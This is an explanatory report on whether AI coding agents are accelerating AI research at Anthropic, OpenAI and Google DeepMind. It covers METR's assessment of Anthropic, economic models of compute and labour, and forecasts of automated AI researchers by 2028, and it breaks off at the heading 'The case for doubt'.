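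The Rundown AI reports that the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher by October, when more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's use rose from more than $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' use reached $23,000 a day.

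Agent-workdays measure effort, and the results could be much smaller. An agent that spends six hours on a hopeless idea adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours solving an important problem. If two agents fix the same bug separately, the time of both counts. And if a new model did the same work in half the time, the number of agent-workdays would halve, even though OpenAI's researchers would be better off.

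OpenAI has some data that comes closer to measuring research results. The average active experimenter ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any other month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Codex use also rose, but OpenAI had much more compute than in 2025, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from agents. Researchers with cheap agents might also run more experiments that aren't worth running.

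A survey question gives a better idea of what the agents are worth. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40% of its headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60% of the team with agents would get as much done as the whole team without them, which implies an uplift of about 1.7. If each agent-workday were worth a human workday, the uplift in October would have been 6.7. Answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable, and few managers could easily picture their team at 60% of its size. But the gap between 1.7 and 6.7 is so large that the agents' running time clearly can't be used to measure research output.

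### How much does research taste matter?

Research taste is judgement about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing or trusting. Anthropic agrees that people still have more of it than Claude, but doubts that this will hold back progress much.

Its main argument is that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, was such a breakthrough, and so was mixture-of-experts, in which only some parts of a model process each piece of text. But such ideas come years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already very good at this sort of work. Anthropic concludes that progress at large scale depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how soon it gets the results.

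Anthropic also argues that research would accelerate even if Claude never developed good taste, because people could spend nearly all their time setting directions. If setting directions used to take 5% of a researcher's time and Claude took over the rest, the researcher could direct up to twenty times as many projects.

The arithmetic is right, but the company would need twenty times as many worthwhile projects and enough compute for all of them. Somebody would also have to decide which results to trust, which can be a lot of work even in mathematics, where mistakes are easier to identify than in AI research. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

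People who think taste is the scarce part of research can point to Anthropic's experience. Its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. If a team has 100 ideas, ten of which would work, it may have enough compute to test only ten ideas on a large model, even if agents write the code instantly. Choosing at random will then find one good idea on average, while a researcher whose choices are right 40% of the time will find four.

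OpenAI similarly expects that as automation progresses, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It thinks compute may matter more too. Incremental research also requires these choices. Someone who scales up a model and sees five things break has to decide which one matters, whether a small improvement is real, and whether it will hold in a model ten times larger.

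Much of the disagreement depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If the team could try all 100 ideas on small models, and the ones that worked there also worked on large models, it would hardly need taste, because it could test everything. Agents would then be close to doing the whole job. If small experiments are often misleading, someone has to judge which results will hold for large models before the company uses a great deal of compute to find out. In Anthropic's alignment project, a nearly perfect score did not carry over cleanly. That is only one case, and researchers at every large AI company rely on small experiments because they are often useful.

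Models may also be able to learn taste. Anthropic compares it with explaining why a joke is funny and solving linguistic riddles, which models were once bad at and later did well. The rise from 51% to 64% in the next-step test is slight evidence for this view. But a person can check an explanation of a joke in seconds, whereas a research direction can take months to succeed or fail, so a model has far fewer clear examples to learn from. Anthropic accepts that the judgement separating a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more compute and data.

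Epoch AI's tests suggest that models can't yet do a researcher's whole job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answered no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Epoch AI has also given models its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested in November, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the standard. The average includes graphic design, so it doesn't measure taste, and Epoch AI studies frontier models rather than training them. But an agent that can't reliably do a research group's regular work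 is unlikely to be ready to run a laboratory.

OpenAI's researchers have the most direct experience of where the ideas for new models come from. In the interviews that The Rundown AI summarises, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". When OpenAI asked them where a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra had come from, they credited people. But they said that Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Codex's help could have meant anything from suggesting an idea to plotting the graph that led someone to it. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

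## Has AI-written code sped up AI progress?

Suppose that making a better language model takes ten months, four of which are spent writing and fixing code. If agents make the coding eight times faster, it takes half a month, and the whole project takes six and a half months, which is 1.54 times faster. Even if agents did all the coding instantly, the other six months of work would remain, so the project could be at most 1.67 times faster.

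Amdahl's law, which also explains Anthropic's trouble with code review, gives the result for any project. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

*overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

In the example, *p* is 0.4 and *s* is 8. The value of *s* matches the rise in merged code per engineer at Anthropic, which overstates how much faster the engineers work. The value of *p* is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it.

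| Share of the work that agents speed up | That share gets 3 times faster | 8 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.36 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.11 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 2.14 | 3.33 | 5.00 |

Once agents are fast, making them even faster achieves little, and giving them new kinds of work helps much more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, separates these two effects of better technology. Greater efficiency lets the same computing power do more AI research work, which is like raising *s*. Greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, which is like raising *p*.

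### What resists acceleration

Computing power, long training runs, review and decisions are the main limits on how much AI-written code can speed up AI progress. An agent can write the code for 50 experiments in an afternoon, but the experiments still have to wait for chips. Training a large model can take months, and faster coding doesn't make the chips calculate faster, though agents can shorten a run by finding the cause of a crash sooner or making the training code more efficient. People still have to approve changes, decide which results to believe and choose what to train next.

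*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help find better algorithms. According to the paper, the loop could weaken if people can't keep up with the parts of research that agents can't do, or if there is too little computing power for experiments, training, or running the agents. These uses compete, because a chip running a coding agent can't run an experiment at the same time.

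Amdahl's law can underestimate the speedup because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If code becomes faster to produce, they can switch to methods that use more of it, such as trying ten quick variations of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Kwa's formula for researchers' output allows for this. If coding is 40% of the work and researchers produce eight times as much code, the formula gives a 2.3-fold increase in output, compared with 1.54-fold under Amdahl's law. We can't tell from the calculations alone which figure is closer to the truth, so it is better to look at whether the models have been improving faster.

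### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR called its access "unprecedented", according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The access included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. However, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

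METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the team agreed with it.

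An Associated Press report, published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), summarized this as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR was measuring how fast the models' abilities rise, which could double without any change in the release schedule, but a reader could take the summary to mean that new models come out twice as often.

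### The index behind the estimate

The published part of METR's case rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, because a single benchmark is a poor measure of several years of progress when early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, item response theory, which can score a model from results on only some of the benchmarks.

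The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. In a common version:

*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*

The number *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model far above that difficulty should score nearly 100%, and so should a much better model. The benchmark is then saturated, and its scores no longer show which model is better. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so estimates of capability are less certain for its newest models than for older ones.

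METR estimated that Anthropic's progress, as measured by AECI scores, had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers possible errors in each model's score, but not METR's choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on how METR assumes task difficulty is distributed. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so this wider range is a better guide to what the index can establish than the interval is.

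METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR did not choose between these explanations. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast.

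The unreleased models matter because the released ones don't clearly show a lasting change. In the spring, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that came out soon afterwards, was one point above the same trend. From these two scores, one could reasonably have concluded that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

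METR could add unreleased models that Anthropic's staff were using, and it dated each one by when most employees got access. Mowshowitz reports that the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. They also made a lasting acceleration more likely than a single jump, because several models in a row had scored above the old trend.

### How METR separated AI's part from other causes

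Models can start improving faster for reasons other than AI writing code. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, ten months before Claude Code came out. That change is nearly as large as the one METR found at Anthropic. Epoch AI links the acceleration to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

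Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reached a similar conclusion. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which reasoning models drove. So even clear acceleration isn't enough to determine how much AI-written code contributed.

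METR therefore looked for other causes at Anthropic. The most obvious was larger training runs, because a company can usually improve a model by training it with more computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but it could not rule out every other cause. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR judged that causes other than AI had probably been important in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

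That 80% is METR's subjective estimate, which METR called substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each one took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. This is a plausible and direct link between AI-written code and research, but one person's account isn't enough to tell how many of the extra ideas improved a model.

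The figure also implies a smaller speedup from AI than it may seem to. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would still be 1.2 times the old rate. That makes progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old rate, the speedup from AI is about 1.2 times, and if the pace has tripled, it is about 2.1 times. These estimates include everything AI does for Anthropic's researchers, such as debugging and reading results, so AI-written code alone has contributed less.

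Anthropic's staff gave a much larger figure for themselves in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls covered people's own work, where faster coding can save a lot of time without producing a better model any sooner.

### What Anthropic redacted

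METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose whether the company had removed anything and whether any of METR's findings depended heavily on the removed material. METR also listed important evidence it could not discuss, which, according to Bot Mutiny, included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

An outsider would need the redacted evidence to check the 80% figure. An estimate of algorithmic progress, for instance, would help show whether the models were improving because researchers had found better methods or for some other reason. Without it, readers can examine the index but mostly have to trust METR on the cause. The redacted evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

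Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, Brinsa reports, but repeated the company's argument that the details would help its competitors. That concern is reasonable if some of the evidence describes new training methods, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which alone decided what to remove. METR admitted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

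Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, so METR didn't reach a conclusion on that split.

### Anthropic's August estimate

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2," although Claude was by then writing what the company called a "large majority" of its merged production code. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident of this speed estimate than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

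The private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". Brinsa is right that the public wording hid how close the estimate was to two. This matters because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

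In its August estimate, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's "twice as fast" compared progress in 2026 with progress in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic had also changed in other ways since then. METR's central figures imply that AI made progress about 1.67 times as fast, rather than two, so both organisations could be right.

Estimates of the speedup have risen faster than some specialists expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but that Anthropic estimated 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report.

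### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI was not significantly speeding up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), DeepMind's internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

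About 88% of DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute something. If all changes took equal effort and agents saved time only on the other 12%, then by Amdahl's law DeepMind's coding would be at most 1.14 times faster. The real gain must be larger, since an engineer who guides an agent for ten minutes may save an hour of typing. Still, the time people spend steering limits how much faster the work can get.

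Some projects at Google have sped up far more. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that agents and developers finished a complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. Migrations suit agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do, while research code often has no earlier version to copy.

DeepMind's result is good evidence that a company with mostly AI-written code isn't necessarily making faster progress. It is weaker evidence that AI contributed nothing. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory needs more and more research effort just to keep the same pace, and AI could have supplied some of that effort while the index stayed steady.

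A few weeks later, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He seems to have meant only that AI helps to build the next models, since full recursive self-improvement would be hard to reconcile with 88% of code changes needing human help.

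The pace may have changed between the report and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing AI's contribution to an unchanged pace. The October report deserves more weight, because it used an index and DeepMind had little to gain from understating its progress. DeepMind's steady trend and Anthropic's probable doubling could also both be accurate. Google's engineers mostly use its own Gemini models, though some DeepMind employees have access to Claude Code, and each company measures progress with its own index.

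### Can research labour replace computing power?

If AI gives a company ten times as much research labour but no more chips, how much more research it does depends on how easily labour can replace chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. In a bakery, the elasticity between bakers and ovens is low, because if the number of bakers doubles and there is still only one oven, the extra bakers mostly wait to use it.

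Suppose labour *L* has a weight of 0.55 and computing power *C* a weight of 0.45, each measured as a multiple of its earlier level. A standard formula then gives:

*research output = (0.55·L^r + 0.45·C^r)^(1/r), where σ = 1/(1 − r)*

| σ | What it means | Output with 10 times the labour and the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Every experiment needs a fixed amount of both | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | Labour can replace a little compute | 2.0 |
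| 1 | Labour can replace a fair amount | 3.5 |
| 2 | Labour replaces compute easily | 4.8 |

(At σ = 1 the formula simplifies to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45.) Ten times the labour could therefore mean no extra research or nearly five times as much, depending on σ, which nobody has measured well.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu made the first empirical estimates of σ for frontier AI research. Their baseline model suggested that computing power and labour were strong substitutes. An alternative model, which allowed for the increasing computing power needed for experiments on the largest models, put σ at about zero, meaning that extra labour could hardly make up for a shortage of computing power.

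The two models make different assumptions about whether useful experiments must get bigger as companies get more chips. A company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments if small ones remain useful, but no more than before if a useful experiment also needs ten times as many chips. The disagreement over research taste was also about whether results from small models hold for large ones. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and research compute, and they hope to run randomized experiments to get a better estimate.

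More recent economic work hasn't settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability* acknowledges that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back progress, but leaves it out of the model and asks only when AI labour can replace human labour. The model does account for duplicated effort. When many researchers or agents work in parallel, some try the same things, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

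If METR is right about Anthropic, σ is unlikely to be close to zero unless computing power for research also grew much faster than before. If σ were zero, research would need labour and compute in fixed proportions, so extra labour alone could not have doubled the pace. Agents could also have made experiments more efficient, so that the same compute went further. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is useful evidence because METR saw the internal data, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

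*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She argues that a model's capability depends on both its training compute and the quality of the algorithms. Training compute has not been growing faster than before, so algorithms must have improved at more than twice the old rate for overall progress to double. She puts this at roughly 2.5 to 3 times the old rate, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for the uncertainty about METR's figures.

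Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, or 4 to 9 times. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to around 10 times. Like Redwood Research's, her estimate covers everything researchers do, not only coding.

Cotra notes that this figure is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement isn't strong support, since those answers came from emoji votes. The figure is also about five times the uplift that seemed likely for Anthropic's researchers in mid-2026. Models improved between then and October, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Either progress has not quite doubled, or something besides AI labour has caused much of the speedup.

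Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests that much of the speedup came from computing power for research. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips, because otherwise their new ideas would have to wait to be tested. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, which is separate from the compute used to test ideas.

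Tadepalli uses the σ = 1 formula, with the same weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Under it, doubling the rate of software progress with labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute grows by the same factor as labour, doubling the rate takes only twice as much of each. Labour would then account for 55% of the gain. Applied to METR's 80%, that gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half.

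This makes METR's result much easier to reconcile with an uplift of about two. But the argument starts from Anthropic's incentives, and Anthropic has not published figures that would show how much computing power its researchers received. What should count as AI's contribution is also unclear. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because agents had made them worth buying, AI caused that part of the acceleration too, although the agents could not have achieved it without the chips.

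In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reported that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation the training took.

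Kaplan's account supports METR's judgement that larger training runs did not cause the acceleration. It also weakens one step in Cotra's calculation, that algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. That figure holds if growing training compute supplied a third to a half of past progress. If compute had supplied only a fifth, the figure would be 2.25, and AI would need to provide less uplift.

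Computing power still matters, and Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. If algorithms improved twice as fast, the cut would be about 36-fold a year. But researchers have to run experiments to find those algorithms, so a company can train its best model on relatively few chips and still need an enormous number for the experiments.

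## Will there be a fully autonomous AI researcher by 2028?

People at Anthropic still decide most of what to study, even if AI has roughly doubled the pace of the company's progress. OpenAI hopes to hand much more of its research to AI by March 2028, which is where the date in the Axios column comes from. Several other forecasts are for around the same time, but they are not all about the same thing.

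### OpenAI's two targets

Sam Altman announced two targets on a livestream in October 2025. He thought it "plausible" for OpenAI to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). He also warned that the company might fail.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the difference between the intern and the automated researcher in a March 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review. A researcher could give the intern a task that would take a person a few days. The automated researcher would be a group of agents that could work independently on complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, and even economics and politics, The Decoder reported. The interview, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*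 (Heaven, 2026), describes systems that could keep working coherently for as long as a problem required. Pachocki expected this to lead to "a whole research lab in a data center", but he still wanted people "in charge and setting the goals".

"Fully autonomous" is therefore a misleading name for what he described, and "fully automated" is closer. A washing machine is fully automated, but somebody still decides what to wash. On Epoch AI's scale of automation, OpenAI's researcher would fit AL4, where a person still supervises, and only AL5 would be fully autonomous.

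By September, OpenAI was describing a narrower system. It now says it aims to build an automated AI researcher that can work "under human supervision" to make progress in deep learning, the technique behind current AI models, and in alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people intend. This description doesn't mention biology or politics. OpenAI may still want a system that can do all of that, but its current stated target doesn't require one.

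The new wording is also vague about supervision, which could mean anything from a manager approving every experiment to one reading a report once a month. In its statement, OpenAI doesn't specify how much help the system may have or how often it must succeed.

### What the intern can do

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had, by its own measurements, reached the first target. It defined a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

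The word "can" makes this definition easy to meet because it sets no minimum success rate. When OpenAI's agents succeeded at tasks of about one working day, people had stepped in more than half the time. That doesn't disqualify the system, since human interns need help too, but the agents were still far from completing a three-day task without help.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. This probably excluded many open-ended tasks, because they are the hardest to grade.

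METR's evidence gives the announcement some outside support. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. That is about three and a half working days, so the best models could do some tasks as long as those in OpenAI's definition, but would fail half the tasks of that length.

OpenAI met its first deadline, which makes the second more credible. But OpenAI defined the target and measured the result itself, and it will presumably do so again in 2028. The two targets also require different abilities. Jungco describes people deciding what needs doing and agents taking on bounded pieces of it. An automated researcher would have to divide up the problem itself, notice when one of the pieces was a mistake, and change the plan.

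OpenAI also points out that a model improves only when every step of the research goes right, from designing and testing an idea to catching bugs and adding the idea to the main training run. A system could be superhuman at most of these steps and still get stuck on one. People can take over that step for an intern. They could do the same for an automated researcher, but the more often they had to, the less accurate that name would be.

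In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on the day of the announcement, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI's internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He knows more than almost anyone about what OpenAI's unreleased models can do, but readers can't check his reasoning because he didn't describe the results.

Pachocki also acknowledges in the essay that current training methods generally improve skills that are easy to measure faster than skills that are hard to measure. Good research depends on both, which is a reason for doubt. He answers that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything, as long as it surpasses them at enough things. That is true, but it leaves open whether those things include choosing research directions.

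### Extending the trend to March 2028

METR's time horizons are the usual basis for predicting when AI will be able to do long projects. According to the online explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a model's time horizon is the task length at which its estimated chance of success falls to 50%.

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. From November 2026 to March 2028 is 16 months, or about 4.4 doublings:

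*27 hours × 2^(16 / 3.6) ≈ 590 hours*

That is almost fifteen 40-hour weeks. A model that could work through a fifteen-week project from a single instruction would do much of what OpenAI wants from its automated researcher.

The result depends heavily on how fast time horizons double. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that they were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. At threefold a year, a time horizon of 27 hours would grow to only about 117 hours, or three 40-hour work weeks, by March 2028.

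The post forecast that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power used for reinforcement learning. A company can quickly raise that share from 1% to 10%, but another tenfold increase would leave no chips for anything else. Once the share stops rising, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total.

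METR's November rate doesn't show this slowdown. Older figures fit it well, but they probably aren't comparable with November's because METR added much longer and harder tasks in between. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a 12-hour horizon, and going from that to 27 hours in nine months would mean doubling every 7.7 months, close to the pace before 2024.

The same problem affects a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of METR. In January, she guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to her original guess, though it was measured with newer tasks and might have been higher with the old ones.

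*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on its estimates of how long tasks take people. METR treats these estimates as exact, even when only a few people tried a task or none of them finished it. Allowing for this changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less certain. If METR's human times were all too high or too low by about as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, turning 590 hours into roughly 260 or 1,360.

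The doubling time in METR's trend would be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. They would have finished those tasks faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have, so METR would have underestimated how long the hard tasks take. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### Why 590 hours might not be enough

A time horizon of 590 hours would still mean failing at half of all fifteen-week tasks. To see what it would mean for more reliable work, suppose that the chance of success on a task of length *t*, for a model with time horizon *h*, is:

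*chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h)*

METR fits a similar curve to each model's results, but the curve may fall more or less steeply than this one.

| Required success rate (illustrative) | Longest task with a 27-hour horizon | Longest task with a 590-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 590 hours |
| 80% | 7 hours | 150 hours |
| 99% | 16 minutes | 6 hours |

On this curve, a model that completed half of its fifteen-week projects would get 99% of tasks right only if they took less than a working day. An automated researcher wouldn't need to complete 99% of its research projects, since people don't either. But a long project contains many smaller tasks that have to be done correctly.

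Frequent failure matters less if someone can tell when a result is wrong. If a model succeeds half the time and its failures are unrelated, at least one of three attempts will succeed 87.5% of the time. But unless the company has a test that identifies the successful attempt, someone has to work out which of three fifteen-week projects with different conclusions to believe.

METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks that do have such a test, and fast progress on them may not carry over to the rest of research. METR therefore also gave models tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical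 arguments and did worse than people.

Designing evaluations is part of an AI researcher's job, so the first result bears directly on OpenAI's 2028 target. But a score of zero is hard to extrapolate from. The models' designs could be improving quickly and still fall short of what METR would use, so the score would stay at zero until it suddenly rose. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

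### What other forecasters are predicting

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicts a more autonomous system than the one OpenAI is aiming for, though his forecast allows nine more months. In May 2026, he told Axios that by the end of 2028 there would more likely than not be an AI system that someone could tell to "make a better version of yourself", and that it would do so "completely autonomously". He put the chance at 60% or more.

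Jared Kaplan predicts only that people will decide between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI train itself. If everyone decided against it, his forecast would still be correct, but the system Clark describes might never exist.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. The group defines this as roughly the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. People could still be useful then, because a company might do better with both than with AI alone. But the standard is much higher than OpenAI's target, which an automated researcher could meet without being better than the best people.

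| Forecaster | Event | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (a target) | An AI researcher that works under human supervision | By March 2028 |
| Clark | A model that trains its successor entirely by itself | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| Kaplan | A decision on whether to let AI train itself | Between 2027 and 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers alone are worth more to a company than the best human researchers alone | Probably in 2027, without a major slowdown |

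Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most optimistic forecaster on AI progress, had given its Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group changed its mind because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. It calculated from METR's main figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid AI progress.

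That is a large change to base mostly on one uncertain estimate. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times rather than 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues published within five days of METR's report and said their modelling might contain errors, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to affect their main conclusions.

Cotra went further in a post the day after METR's report, pointing out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. As a simplified example, suppose AI research now runs at twice its old speed and takes six months to make AI good enough to double that speed again. The next doubling then takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and the one after that three weeks. The total time never exceeds a year, however many doublings there are.

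This happens only if each doubling of speed requires the same amount of progress as the last. If each doubling requires twice as much as the last, every doubling takes six months, and research would be only four times faster after a year. Nobody knows how quickly the required progress will grow, so Cotra's extrapolation is more useful as a warning than as a forecast.

### The case for doubt

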